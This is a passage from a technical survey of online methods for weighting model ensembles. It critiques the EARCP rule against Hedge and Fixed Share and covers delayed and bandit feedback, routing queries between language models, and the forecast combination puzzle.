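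With α = 0, however, the moving average is just the latest loss, and so is the performance score. Hedge's weights depend on each model's running total of losses, and the proof of its bound needs this because the best model's total loss has to appear in the final sum. That total never appears if each round's weights depend only on the previous round's loss.

For example, in a stream of 1,000 rounds, one model is always right and loses 0 per round, and the other is always wrong and loses 1. The theorem's η is 0.037. After every round, the right model's score is 1 higher than the other's, so its weight is e^0.037/(e^0.037 + 1) = 0.509. The weight never rises further because evidence doesn't accumulate. The ensemble loses 0.49 per round and ends with a regret of 491, well above the bound of 37. Hedge with the same η would have a regret of about 19.

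Larger values of η_s do not restore the guarantee. The table compares this stream with three others, all 1,000 rounds long, that use η_s = 5. The performance score uses α = 0.9.

| Stream | Settings | Regret | Claimed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model always right, one always wrong | α = 0, β = 1, theorem's η, no floor | 491 | 37 |
| Two models alternate | β = 1, no floor | 493 | 37 |
| One model always right, one always wrong | β = 1, floor 0.05 | 48 | 37 |
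| One model always right, two always wrong and in agreement | β = 0.7, floor 0.05 | 213 | 67 |

In the third row, EARCP behaves sensibly. It puts 95% of the weight on the right model after one round, but the floor permanently keeps 4.8% on the other. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the stream, while the claimed limit grows only with the square root of that length, and the regret passes the limit after about 600 rounds. Any rule with a fixed floor or a fixed memory eventually exceeds a limit of this kind, so this row shows a fault in the theorem more than in the algorithm.

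The fourth row shows a fault in the algorithm. The two wrong models agree with each other and never with the right one, so their scaled agreement is 1 and the right model's is 0. Their scaled performance is 0 and the right model's is 1. The combined scores are 0.7 for the right model and 0.3 for each wrong one, and the softmax gives the two wrong models 21% of the weight between them. This share stays the same however many rounds are run, so the regret passes the claimed limit after about 100 rounds.

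The problem gets worse when more models are wrong. If nine models out of ten always give the same wrong answer, they hold 55% of the weight permanently, even if the tenth is never wrong. The preprint warns that agreement can amplify errors when several models are wrong together, and it proposes the floor as protection. But the floor doesn't help in these examples, because every weight is already above 5%.

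Amega recommends a lower β, which gives agreement more influence, for streams that change a lot. This would make the weighting worse after a shift. With β = 0.4, the two wrong models in the fourth row would hold 84% of the weight. When β is below 0.5, min-max scaling lets the model with the highest agreement and the worst record outrank the model with the best record and the lowest agreement.

The documentation's own examples run into these problems. In one, a self-driving car's perception system detects a sudden obstacle while the other two systems call for a gentle slowdown and for staying in lane. According to the documentation, EARCP immediately shifts weight to the perception and traffic-rule systems, but the formula cannot do this. The performance scores stay the same until an outcome arrives, and a system that disagrees with the others gets a lower agreement score, so the perception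 system's weight would fall just when it was needed.

Another example uses one language model as two "experts", one with a low temperature and a factual prompt, the other with a high temperature and a creative prompt. With only two experts, both get the same agreement score, so the 30% of the combined score that comes from agreement does not distinguish them. Two copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

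### What still works

EARCP's smoothing and bounded scores solve Hedge's slow recovery. In the running example, with β = 1 and no floor, B's weight is 0.7% while A is ahead. Seven rounds after the swap, B's smoothed loss drops below A's, and B's weight jumps to 99.3%. EARCP's total loss is 21.7, compared with 40.1 for Hedge.

Smoothing and bounded scores make this possible. The smoothing limits how long old losses count, which accounts for the seven rounds. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so no model can have more than e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of another, and in a pool of four no weight can fall below 0.2%. EARCP also calculates its weights afresh from the scores in each round, so a small weight in one round does not reduce the model's weight in later rounds.

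A neglected model can therefore regain weight even without the floor. The floor in step 6 applies only to the output weights, just before the prediction, and does not change when B takes the lead. In the running example, it raises the total loss from 21.7 to 23.3, because B keeps 4.8% of the weight while A is better and A keeps 4.8% afterwards.

This changes how to read the ablation in which a zero floor led to collapse. Without a floor, the weights do concentrate, and a model that clearly outperforms the other three gets 98% of the weight. But the collapse lasts only while that model has the lowest smoothed loss, whereas under Hedge it can outlast the model's advantage by hundreds of rounds. The floor mainly pulls the weights towards equality, which preserves some of the benefit of averaging. If four models have independent errors with variance 1, the ensemble's error variance is 0.96 when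 one model has a weight of 0.980, 0.76 after the floor is applied, and 0.25 with equal weights.

Lowering η_s would also move the weights towards equality, while still distinguishing between the weaker models. In the clear-winner case, η_s = 3 with no floor gives the winner a weight of 0.870, almost the same as η_s = 5 with the floor.

### Simple repairs

Most of EARCP's problems come from the rescaling in step 3, which many streams don't need. Amega already requires losses between 0 and 1, and agreement scores also lie in that range, so the two signals are on comparable scales without it. Removing the step stops the alternating models from causing heavy losses, but it also makes the weights respond less to a real gap, so the operator has to raise η_s to compensate.

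A compromise is for step 3 of EARCP to divide by the range or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar when scoring tasks in a curriculum. It divides one of its two signals by the larger of the two signals' averages, so that scaling alone cannot inflate a weak signal.

The table compares these options on the running example and on the two alternating models. All EARCP versions use α = 0.9, β = 1 and η_s = 5.

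| Rule | Running example, total loss | Alternating models, loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| EARCP as published, with the floor | 23.3 | 0.95 |
| EARCP without the floor | 21.7 | 0.99 |
| Range of at least 0.2, no floor | 22.2 | 0.79 |
| No scaling, no floor | 32.1 | 0.57 |
| Fixed Share, η = 0.5, σ = 0.01 | 27.9 | 0.56 |
| Equal weights | 40 | 0.50 |

No row is best on both streams. The minimum range of 0.2 suits the running example because the real gap there is exactly 0.2. In practice, an operator would have to estimate the typical gap from past data. The published version does well on the running example because that stream has no noise, so every lead reflects a real difference between the models.

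If the losses have no natural limit, the operator still needs protection against a change of units. AdaHedge provides it without hiding the size of a gap between models. Its weights do not depend on the units, and De Rooij and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every model's loss in a round does not change them either. Rescaling leaves the weights unchanged only if it uses one constant for the whole stream, so a round with a small gap still counts for less than a round with a large one. Min-max scaling picks a new constant in every round. But AdaHedge never discounts old losses, so it would need smoothing or sharing before it could follow a shift.

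The floor is easy to correct. In the example with a clear winner among four models, the hard minimum described earlier gives the winner exactly 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) calls this the projection update. Multiplying every softmax weight by 1 − N·w_min and then adding w_min also works, and gives the winner 0.834 and the others 0.055 each. With either method, w_min cannot exceed 1/N, so the floor for a pool of 50 models can be at most 0.02, and in practice must be much lower.

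An exact output floor still gives no guarantee when the best model changes. To get one, the operator can store the weights themselves and redistribute part of the weight among the models after each update, as Fixed Share does. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) applies Fixed Share to an investment portfolio, where each expert uses a different length of past data and the losses include trading costs. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) proves a slightly better regret bound for the sharing update than for projection.

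Fixed Share also gives less weight to the two models that are always wrong. With η = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, they get about 1.7% of the weight between them, compared with 21% under EARCP. Most of that difference comes from leaving agreement out. An operator who wants to keep the agreement signal can limit the harm by calculating a second set of weights from agreement and giving it a small fixed share ε of the final weights. With losses between 0 and 1, this adds at most ε to the loss in any round, however wrong the majority is. At ε = 0.05, the added loss is at most 50 over 1,000 rounds.

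The operator can also leave agreement out of the weights and use it only to flag doubtful cases. In the documentation's medical example, a case goes to a doctor when one model's reading of the patient's symptoms conflicts with another's reading of the lab results.

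## When outcomes arrive late or only for the model used

The previous sections assumed that every model's loss is known before the next prediction, but in many applications it isn't. Nobody can score a six-week-ahead forecast until the six weeks have passed. If a service sends each question to only one language model, its operators don't find out how the others would have answered.

### Updating with late outcomes

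If each loss arrives D rounds late, the ensemble makes each forecast before seeing the outcomes of the previous D forecasts. The simplest approach keeps the same update rule and applies it whenever a loss arrives, scoring each model on the prediction it made when the forecast was issued.

When outcomes arrive late, the weights lag behind a shift by the delay plus the crossover time caused by the rule's memory. In the running example, with α = 0.9 and η = 5, B takes the lead 7 rounds after the swap. A 10-round delay increases this to 17 rounds and raises the total loss from 21.7 to 24.7.

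Shortening the memory recovers little of this. With α = 0.5 the lag would be 11 rounds, but at the noise level used earlier the rule would rank the models wrongly 21% of the time. The delay adds the same loss after every swap for any α, so it doesn't change the best memory length in that rough tally.

If the delay is long enough, adaptive weights do worse than equal weights. A rule that moves all the weight to whichever model appears best stays on the wrong model for the whole delay after the better model changes, while equal weights are in effect right half the time. If the better model changes every 100 rounds and the weights take 7 rounds to cross over, equal weights do better once the delay exceeds about 43 rounds.

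### What delay does to regret

One old method, replication, avoids the problem of outstanding forecasts by running D + 1 separate copies of the weighting rule. The copies take turns, so each one sees the outcome of its last prediction before it makes another. If the copies use Hedge, each handles T/(D + 1) rounds, and their regret bounds add up to

(D + 1) · √((T/(D + 1)) · ln N / 2) = √((D + 1) · T · ln N / 2)

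A delay of D rounds therefore multiplies the bound by √(D + 1), and no rule can improve on that growth in the worst case. A delay of three rounds doubles the bound. With six models and 26 forecasts a year, the doubled bound is 9.7, compared with a largest possible loss of 26.

Replication wastes data, since each copy learns from only a fraction of the outcomes. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps one set of weights and fills in the missing losses with guesses called hints. A simple hint assumes that every missing loss resembles the latest one to arrive. Good hints remove much of the regret that delay adds, while with bad hints regret still grows at the same √(D + 1) rate.

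*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the regret under delay into the regret without delay and a term for how far the predictions drift while outcomes are missing. Delay adds less regret when the weights move slowly, so a delayed rule needs a lower sensitivity. For strongly curved losses, which include squared error on a limited range, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T when the longest delay is fixed.

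### Forecasts weeks and months ahead

Flaspohler and colleagues tested their rules on temperature and rainfall forecasts for 514 locations in the western United States. The ensemble combined six models, some based on physics and some on machine learning. It issued 26 forecasts a year from 2011 to 2020, and each time it made two or three forecasts before learning the outcome of the first. The table shows the root mean squared errors of their best rule, DORM+, and of the best of the six models over the ten years.

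| Forecast | Best single model | DORM+ |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, 3–4 weeks ahead | 21.97 | 21.68 |
| Rainfall, 5–6 weeks ahead | 21.99 | 21.84 |
| Temperature, 3–4 weeks ahead | 2.253 | 2.247 |
| Temperature, 5–6 weeks ahead | 2.270 | 2.303 |

DORM+ beat the best model by about 1% on rainfall, roughly matched it on the shorter temperature forecast, and was 1.5% worse on the longer one. The operator did not have to know the best model in advance. The replicated version did worse than DORM+ on all four tasks.

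Like MLpol, DORM+ bases each model's weight on how much less it has lost than the ensemble. However, DORM+ resets negative totals to zero after every round, so a weak model never builds up a deficit. In the running example without delay, the simplest rule of this kind moves all the weight to B two rounds after the swap and loses 20.4 in total, against 40.1 for MLpol. That example has no noise, which could mislead the rule. Flaspohler and colleagues suspect that this ability to follow a changing best model helped DORM+ in their tests.

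A newer application has much longer delays. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, forecast UK inflation 1 to 24 months ahead with three models. One uses only past inflation, another uses macroeconomic data, and the third uses statistics on individual shop prices. They weight the models with a delayed version of Fixed Share, separately for each horizon:

1. When a month's inflation figure comes out, they score the forecasts that the models made for it h months earlier and update the weights.
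2. Before using the weights for a new forecast, they apply the share step h times, once for each month between the forecast and its target.

The second step moves the weights closer to equal as the horizon grows. With a share rate of 0.02, a model that held all the weight before this step keeps 98.7% of it at one month ahead and 74% at 24 months. This makes sense because a record that stops two years before the target is weaker evidence of which model will be best.

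The combined forecast did about as well as the past-inflation model before 2020. After 2020 it had a lower mean absolute error at all 24 horizons, and the weight on the shop-price model peaked in 2023. The comparison somewhat favors the method because Chen and colleagues chose which models to include using a test on the whole evaluation period, from 2007 to 2024. A forecaster in 2019 could not have used the inflation surge as evidence for including the shop-price model.

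Their regret bound also suggests that η should shrink in proportion to 1/√h, so the 24-month forecast would need about a fifth of the sensitivity of the one-month forecast. The main results use η = 0.5 throughout. Economic outcomes may also change after they arrive, because statistical offices revise many series. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem.

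### When only the used model's loss arrives

With partial feedback, the operator uses one model per round and sees only that model's loss. The weights become the probabilities of choosing each model, and the operator no longer averages predictions. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing them.

When outcomes arrive only for the model used, the loss estimate for an unused model never updates, so a wrong ranking can become permanent. Suppose a rule tries A and B once each in the running example and from then on uses the model with the lower smoothed loss. After the swap, A's smoothed loss climbs from 0.1 towards 0.3. B's is still 0.3 from its single trial, so it is never the lower of the two and the rule never tries B again. The total loss is 40.2.

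A rule can settle on the worse model even without a shift. If B's average loss is 0.2 lower than A's from the start and each loss has a standard deviation of 0.3, B will look worse about one time in three after each model is tried once. A rule without exploration will then use A and switch to B only if A's record gets bad enough.

A floor on the chance of using each model solves this. Unlike the floors under full feedback, this one provides information, and it has to be much larger. With ten observations of B, we could estimate its average loss to within about 0.1, which is half the gap between the models. The table shows how long it takes to collect them.

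| Floor | Rounds to recover, full feedback | Rounds to see B ten times, partial feedback | Cost per 1,000 stable rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 100 | 20 |
| 5% | 29 | 200 | 10 |
| 1% | 46 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 10,000 | 0.2 |

The waiting time is proportional to 1/w_min, not log(1/w_min). If the models swap every S rounds and the operator needs n observations to notice the swap, the loss per regime is about gap · (w_min · S + n/w_min), which is smallest at w_min = √(n/S). For n = 10 and S = 1,000, the best w_min is 10%, compared with 1% under full feedback.

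### Importance weighting and EXP3

EXP3 is the standard way to run exponential weights with partial feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. Set the chance of using each model to p_i = (1 − γ)·w_i + γ/N, where γ is the exploration rate.
2. Draw one model at random with these chances, use it and observe its loss.
3. Give that model an estimated loss of ℓ_i/p_i and every other model an estimated loss of 0.
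4. Update the weights with Hedge, using the estimated losses.

The division in step 3, called importance weighting, keeps a model from accumulating less loss just because the operator used it less. The average estimate is p_i · (ℓ_i/p_i) + (1 − p_i) · 0 = ℓ_i, which is the model's actual loss.

But it can be very noisy when p_i is small. Suppose B has a loss of 0.3 every time the operator uses it, and η is 0.5.

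| Chance of using B | Estimated loss when used | Standard deviation of the estimate | Factor on B's weight after one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 30 | 3.0 | 0.0000003 |

With a 1% floor, a single trial nearly eliminates B's stored weight, even though B's loss was ordinary. The usual protection is to keep η below the smallest p_i, here 0.01, so that one trial cannot reduce a weight by more than a factor of e. With η at about 0.01, a model with a stored weight of 1% needs about 2,300 rounds to overtake its rival, even if its loss is lower by 0.2 per round.

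EXP3's regret bound grows like √(N·T·ln N), √N times Hedge's, because the operator observes only one of the N losses each round. Like Hedge, EXP3 adds up all past losses. Its exploration supplies fresh data about a neglected model, but that model's weight stays low until better recent results offset its earlier losses, so operators also need discounting or weight sharing when the stream changes.

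Predicting how unused models would have done can reduce the need to explore. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor trained on past performance data to estimate outcomes for some of the unused models. The method divides each estimate by the chance of obtaining it, as in EXP3, and requires a minimum chance of using each model. If the predictor is accurate, estimates for m extra models per round reduce the exploration term in the regret bound by a factor of √(m + 1). Large prediction errors can cancel that gain, so a second version also runs an ordinary bandit rule and learns which of the two to use. After a shift, a predictor trained on old data would tend to rank the models as it did before.

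### Routing queries between language models

Language model services are now a common setting for partial feedback. A router picks one model for each query because running all of them would multiply the cost. Providers also change prices and sometimes update a model without announcing it.

A router that receives outcomes only for the model it used can collapse onto one model. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained four routers on ten models with this partial feedback and no prior data in *OrcaRouter*, a report by the company that makes the router. The four scored between 69.8 and 70.7 on a benchmark that combines accuracy and cost, while always using DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3. One of them sent 72.8% of queries to a single model and used only about two of the ten. Their entry in the benchmark's public ranking scored 72.1. It started from prompts that all ten models had answered, but it also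 had more training data, so full feedback may not explain the whole difference.

#### ParetoBandit: discounting and a bonus for unused models

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, designed a router for changing prices and quality. For each model, a linear regression predicts the quality of its answer from features of the prompt. The router picks the model with the highest sum of three parts:

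- the predicted quality;
- a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for models with little recent data;
- a cost penalty, which rises when recent spending exceeds a budget set by the operator.

The regressions discount old results by a factor of 0.997 per request, which gives a memory length of 333 requests. While a model is unused, its bonus grows, doubling after about 460 requests and reaching at most about 14 times its original size.

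The tests used stored answers from three models whose cost per request differed by a factor of up to 530. Another language model had scored the answers from 0 to 1. Each test had 608 ordinary requests, then 608 after a change, then 608 after the change was reversed.

In one test, the price of the most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell to almost nothing. The router used it more, and average quality rose by 0.071 with the tightest budget. When the old price returned, spending settled at 1.04 times the budget. A version that discounted old observations but had no budget control spent 2.6 times the budget before the price fell and 5.5 times after it returned. It overspent because discounting makes the router's estimates less certain for models it rarely uses, which raises their exploration bonus, and the rarely used model in this pool was the expensive one.

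In the other test, the quality of Mistral Large fell from about 0.92 to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. With a medium budget, the router sent it 50% of requests, down from 71%. After the model's quality recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and the router's average quality reached 97.5% of its original level. In a wider set of simulations, 608 requests were enough for the router to regain 97% of its original quality after drops of up to about 17%. Doubling the recovery period raised that limit to about 30%.

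Mistral Large still handled half of the requests at its worst, so the router kept receiving plenty of data about it. The test is therefore weak evidence about a model that has dropped out of use. Taberner-Miller notes that under a budget the cost penalty can outweigh the bonus, which leaves an expensive model unused even when the router is very uncertain about it. The discount factor was also tuned on a simulated failure of Mistral Large, though with different prompts and a larger drop.

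#### Sliding windows that force a retry

A sliding window can guarantee that every model is retried. If the rule counts only results from the last W rounds, a model that has been idle that long has no average left and the rule has to use it again, so each model is tried at least about once every W rounds. With W = 100 in the running example, these trials add about 2 to the total loss per 1,000 stable rounds, the same as a 1% floor. The window forces a retry within about 100 rounds, whereas under the floor a model has a 37% chance of going unused for 100 rounds in a row.

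*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) uses a sliding window but does not guarantee that a neglected model is retried. It studies systems in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs for hard optimisation problems. The shift arises without being introduced deliberately, because each model's usefulness changes as the programs improve. The router credits a model when later programs improve on its output, and uses the sliding window so that this credit reflects the model's current usefulness. It matched the best single model on five problems, beat it on several, and cut costs by up to 65.6% compared with always using the strongest model. Its exploration bonus depends on how often a model has been used over the whole run, so the bonus does not grow while the model is unused. A model that was used heavily early on could therefore stay neglected unless the other models' scores fell. A forced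 retry would prevent this.

### Learning from a limited number of labels

Even the used model's loss may be unavailable if someone has to judge each answer. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, allow only m labels over T rounds. Every T/m rounds, their method requests a label for the current or an earlier prompt, choosing the one whose features add most to what the labelled prompts already cover.

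The comparison is between labels that reveal every model's score and labels that reveal only the score of the model used. The table gives the total regret relative to the best model for each prompt, over 60,000 prompts and six models.

| Labels | Every model's score | Only the used model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 1,839 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

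Each label of the first kind contains six scores, so the rows do not compare equal amounts of scoring. But 1,000 of these labels (6,000 scores) gave much lower regret than 10,000 scores of only the models used. Scoring all the models on the same prompt gives data about the neglected ones without sending more users to them.

Choosing earlier prompts to label, instead of labelling whichever prompt had just arrived, helped when labels covered only the model used. With 10,000 labels, it reduced regret from 2,538 to 1,839. It made no real difference with full labels, and with 1,000 full labels it was slightly worse. The models' scores never changed in these experiments. If a provider had updated a model, a label for an old answer would measure the old version, so an operator who expects shifts should label recent prompts.

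An ensemble can also learn its averaging weights from occasional labels. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) combines the ratings of a small specialised model and a large general one, and updates the two weights when a person rates the same item. The method's average regret against the best fixed combination provably shrinks towards zero.

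### Three ways to refresh a neglected model's record

An operator with partial feedback can keep a fixed floor, add an uncertainty bonus or occasionally run every model on the same input.

| Method | When the neglected model runs | Main cost | Main weakness after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | At random, at a constant rate | Worse answers for some users | Slow unless the floor is large |
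| Uncertainty bonus | When its bonus exceeds its remembered deficit | Worse answers, but fewer of them | Retries a once-poor model late, or never if the bonus has a limit |
| Occasional evaluation of all models | On a schedule | Extra computing and scoring | Slow if evaluations are rare |

The floor is the easiest to reason about because its rate of exploration does not depend on the model's record, but it wastes trials on models that are clearly bad. An uncertainty bonus uses fewer trials on those models and more on close rivals, which suits a stable stream. After a shift, this is a drawback, because a model's poor past results delay its retry even though it may no longer be worse than the others.

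Evaluating all the models on the same requests gives the best data because differences in difficulty cancel, and users still receive the answer of the model with the best record. The cost depends on which models are in the pool. In the ParetoBandit tests, running all three models on one request would cost about 1.6 cents, roughly 24 times the medium budget for a request. Running them all on one request in 100 would add about 24% to spending, before the cost of scoring the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for nearly all of that, so the operator could evaluate the two cheaper models far more often and the expensive one only on a small random sample.

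## When adaptive weights beat equal weights

### The forecast combination puzzle

Adaptive weights clearly beat equal weights on the Météo-France temperatures, but economists have often found the opposite. In 2004, Stock and Watson compared many ways of combining forecasts of output growth in seven countries. The combinations did well, but the best were often those that made little or no use of past data to set the weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes this as the forecast combination puzzle, in which weights estimated to be optimal often give a larger mean squared error than equal weights.

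The strong performance of equal weights is a puzzle because the best fixed mix can't be worse, and estimating that mix for N models only takes an ordinary regression with N − 1 unknown weights.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

Suppose two unbiased models have weights w and 1 − w. The ensemble's error variance is then

V* + (w − w*)² · D

where w* is the best weight, V* is the variance at that weight, and D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w*)² · D more than the best weights. An estimated weight that is right on average but scatters around w* costs its own variance times D. Since D appears in both, estimation pays only if the standard deviation of the estimated weight is smaller than the distance between w* and ½.

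This calculation assumes that the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it multiplies. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, showed that without this independence, the combination can be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased.

In the earlier example of two models with independent errors and variances of 1 and 1.2, the best weights give a variance only 0.0045 lower than equal weights do. Estimating the weights by regression on T past rounds adds about V*/T to the variance, which here is 0.545/T. The operator therefore needs about 120 rounds to match equal weights. With variances of 1 and 4, the gain is 0.45 and a handful of rounds is enough.

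Adding a shock with variance 1 that no model could have predicted raises the variance of every mix by 1, so the gain from the best weights is still 0.0045. But V* is now 1.545, and breaking even takes about 340 rounds.

In a shifting stream, the operator may not have that many relevant rounds. Setting α = 0.9 amounts to using about 19 rounds of data. In the example without the shock, estimating the weight from that much data adds about 0.029 to the variance, six times what the best weights could gain.

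### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little to begin with. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, asked how large the gain can be in realistic cases. For N unbiased models and T past rounds, they start from

advantage of estimated weights = G − L* · (N − 1)/T

where G is the gain from knowing the best weights and L* is the loss of the best mix, including the part of the outcome that nobody can predict.

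They first looked at forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all forecast at least 40 of the same quarters. On data not used to estimate the weights, equal weights beat estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated, usually strongly.

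Elliott and Liao then generated random error patterns with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative best weights. In the vast majority of cases, equal weights did less than 5% worse than the best weights. With seven models, having to estimate the weights makes the forecast about 6% worse when there are 100 past rounds and 3% worse when there are 200. Nearly all the possible gains over equal weights were smaller than the 6% loss, and 90% were smaller than the 3% loss.

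The table gives the mean squared errors from their simulations with seven models and 100 past rounds. Every error includes 1.0 from the unpredictable part of the outcome. The subset method picks the group of models whose plain average did best in the past.

| Error pattern | Best weights, known | Best weights, estimated | Equal weights | Subset method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models with independent errors, five near-copies of each other | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 |
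| Six models with independent errors, one redundant | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 |
| Random correlations, none negative | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| Same, but the best weights may be negative | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

The first row shows the kind of pattern in which equal weights do worst under these restrictions. Equal weighting gives the near-copies five sevenths of the weight although they add nothing, while the best weights are zero for them and equal for the other two models. Dropping models and averaging the rest recovers most of the resulting loss. In the second and third rows, equal weights beat both alternatives that learn from data.

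In the last row, estimated weights win because they can be negative. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) point out in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that when forecasts are highly correlated, the best weights tend to include negative values. Ensembles with non-negative weights give up this gain, but their weights are less extreme when the correlations are poorly estimated.

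If all the models are equally good, a rule that sets weights from past losses, such as Hedge, would only be reacting to noise. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves, for a broad family of scoring rules, that the best constant weights in this case maximise the expected disagreement between the forecasts.

In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained a neural network on simulated series to learn the combination rule. Each series was a mix of two standard statistical models driven by the same shocks. On real data, the network's forecasts were competitive with equal weights, which remained a strong benchmark, and in some cases better.

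### When one member of the pool is bad

Elliott and Liao assume that all the models are about equally accurate. Equal weights look worse when the models differ in accuracy, as in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, a September 2026 study. Its pool had three members: a forecasting model that could not be retrained, and two versions of that model's forecast, one with a fixed correction and one with a correction that kept learning. The team weighted them with Hedge and used each outcome only after the whole forecast period had passed. They also ran Hedge on earlier data to set the starting weights.

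The main test covered seven datasets and four forecasting models, 28 cases in all, with forecasts up to 96 steps ahead. The table shows the change in mean squared error relative to the original forecast.

| Method | Average change | Worst case | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.54% | +9.06% | 24 of 28 |
| Fixed correction alone | −2.24% | −0.09% | 28 of 28 |
| Hedge | −3.99% | +0.15% | 25 of 28 |

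The worst case for equal weights was a set of exchange rates. The learning correction alone raised the error by 65%, and equal weights still gave it a third of the weight. Nothing limits this kind of damage, because when one of three forecasts moves further from the truth, the average moves a third as far, however large the move.

Weights inversely proportional to recent error cut the worst case from 9.7% to 2.8%, though on a slightly different set of scored rounds. But these weights stayed almost equal in nearly every case and did worse than Hedge both on average and in the worst case. The best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight, beat Hedge by a median of 0.8 percentage points.

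The team then applied the method to the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. Hedge lowered the error in all seven, by 0.1% (Belgium) to 57% (Hungary), while equal weights lowered it in four. In Denmark, where the published forecast was already the most accurate, the learning correction alone raised the error by 85%.

These gains seem to come more from identifying bad members than from following shifts. When the team replayed the benchmark tests with Fixed Share, a share rate of 0.01 did 1.41 points worse than Hedge, and a rate close to zero did about as well as Hedge. If the best member had changed often, some sharing should have helped.

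The small worst case also depended on the pool. Adding a fourth member that corrects the forecast by its average recent error raised the average gain on the electricity data from 13.7% to 20.9%, but it made the error in Denmark 5.0% higher than that of the original forecast. The 0.15% in the table is therefore a measurement for one pool, and Hedge's regret bound does not guarantee it.

### Where learning the weights failed

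Several of the study's experiments failed, and they help to show what adaptive weights need.

Starting weights matter when outcomes arrive late. No outcome arrives during the first 96 rounds, so the starting weights apply to all of them. On the exchange rates, a two-member version of the ensemble that started from equal weights ended 5.8% worse than the original forecast, although Hedge later moved all the weight off the bad correction. Starting weights learned from earlier data removed this loss. But in a test with forecasts up to 192 steps ahead, there was too little earlier data to fit the correction reliably. In four of five runs, the bad correction started with over 96% of the weight, and the average error across all five was 23% higher than the original forecast's.

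Some streams are too short to learn weights from. A weekly series on flu-like illness had only 966 rows, which left 98 to 146 test rounds with usable outcomes. A single correction, fitted once and never updated, beat the weighted ensemble in all 50 comparisons, by up to 5.5 points.

Members that learn quickly are also a problem. The team added one that updated itself much faster than the others. By the time an outcome arrived, this member had changed so much that its score applied to an old version. On one dataset, the ensemble became worse than all four of its members.

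Finally, the outcomes used to learn the weights may differ from those used to judge the forecasts. Grid operators publish a provisional demand figure within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. In Italy, the two differ by 9.4% on average. Weights and corrections learned from the provisional figures lowered the error by 10.1% when it was measured against provisional figures, but raised it by 6.2% when it was measured against settled ones. Reweighting could not fix this, because the revision biased every member in the same direction. Learning from the settled figures lowered the error by 50%, even with a 30-day delay.

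### A pool with a clear leader

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, also forecast US economic growth, but their results were very different from those for the professional forecasters. They used echo state networks, which are neural networks with fixed, random internal connections in which only the output layer is trained. Drawing new random connections gives a new model, so a large pool is easy to build. The inputs were 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series.

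Follow the leader and AdaHedge did especially well, with substantially lower errors than individual networks and conventional combinations such as equal weights. Follow the leader did so even though it collapses onto one model by design. The best ensembles had a mean squared error up to 54% lower than a forecast of average past growth, but their advantage over equal weights was smaller.

One likely reason for the contrast with the professional forecasters is that they were about equally accurate, whereas randomly drawn networks with different settings can vary a lot in quality.

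Ballarin and colleagues also worked out how the result depends on the gap Δ between the expected loss of the best model and that of the runner-up. If rounds are independent and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret of follow the leader is at most

2 + (2·ln N + 4)/Δ²

for a stream of any length. The reason is that after t rounds, the best model leads a given rival by about t·Δ in total loss, while noise in that lead grows only like √t. The chance that the rival is ahead is at most e^(−t·Δ²/2). With N models, it takes roughly 2·ln N/Δ² rounds before the leader is probably the right one, and mistakes after that become rare quickly.

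With 100 models, the bound is about 330 for a gap Δ of 0.2 and 1,320 for a gap of 0.1, because halving the gap quadruples the bound. If the models' losses, taken together, are independent from round to round, a version of Hedge with a falling η has a bound proportional to 1/Δ, which gives 240 and 480 for the same gaps.

These numbers are far too high to explain the results on economic growth, because ten years of quarterly data are only 40 rounds and the regret could not exceed 40 under any rule. Ballarin and colleagues describe the bounds as conservative, but in their simulations the regret rose as the gap shrank. In another simulation, the adaptive rules generally had a much larger advantage over simple combinations when the pool contained the best possible predictor, particularly when the other models used only a few of the inputs.

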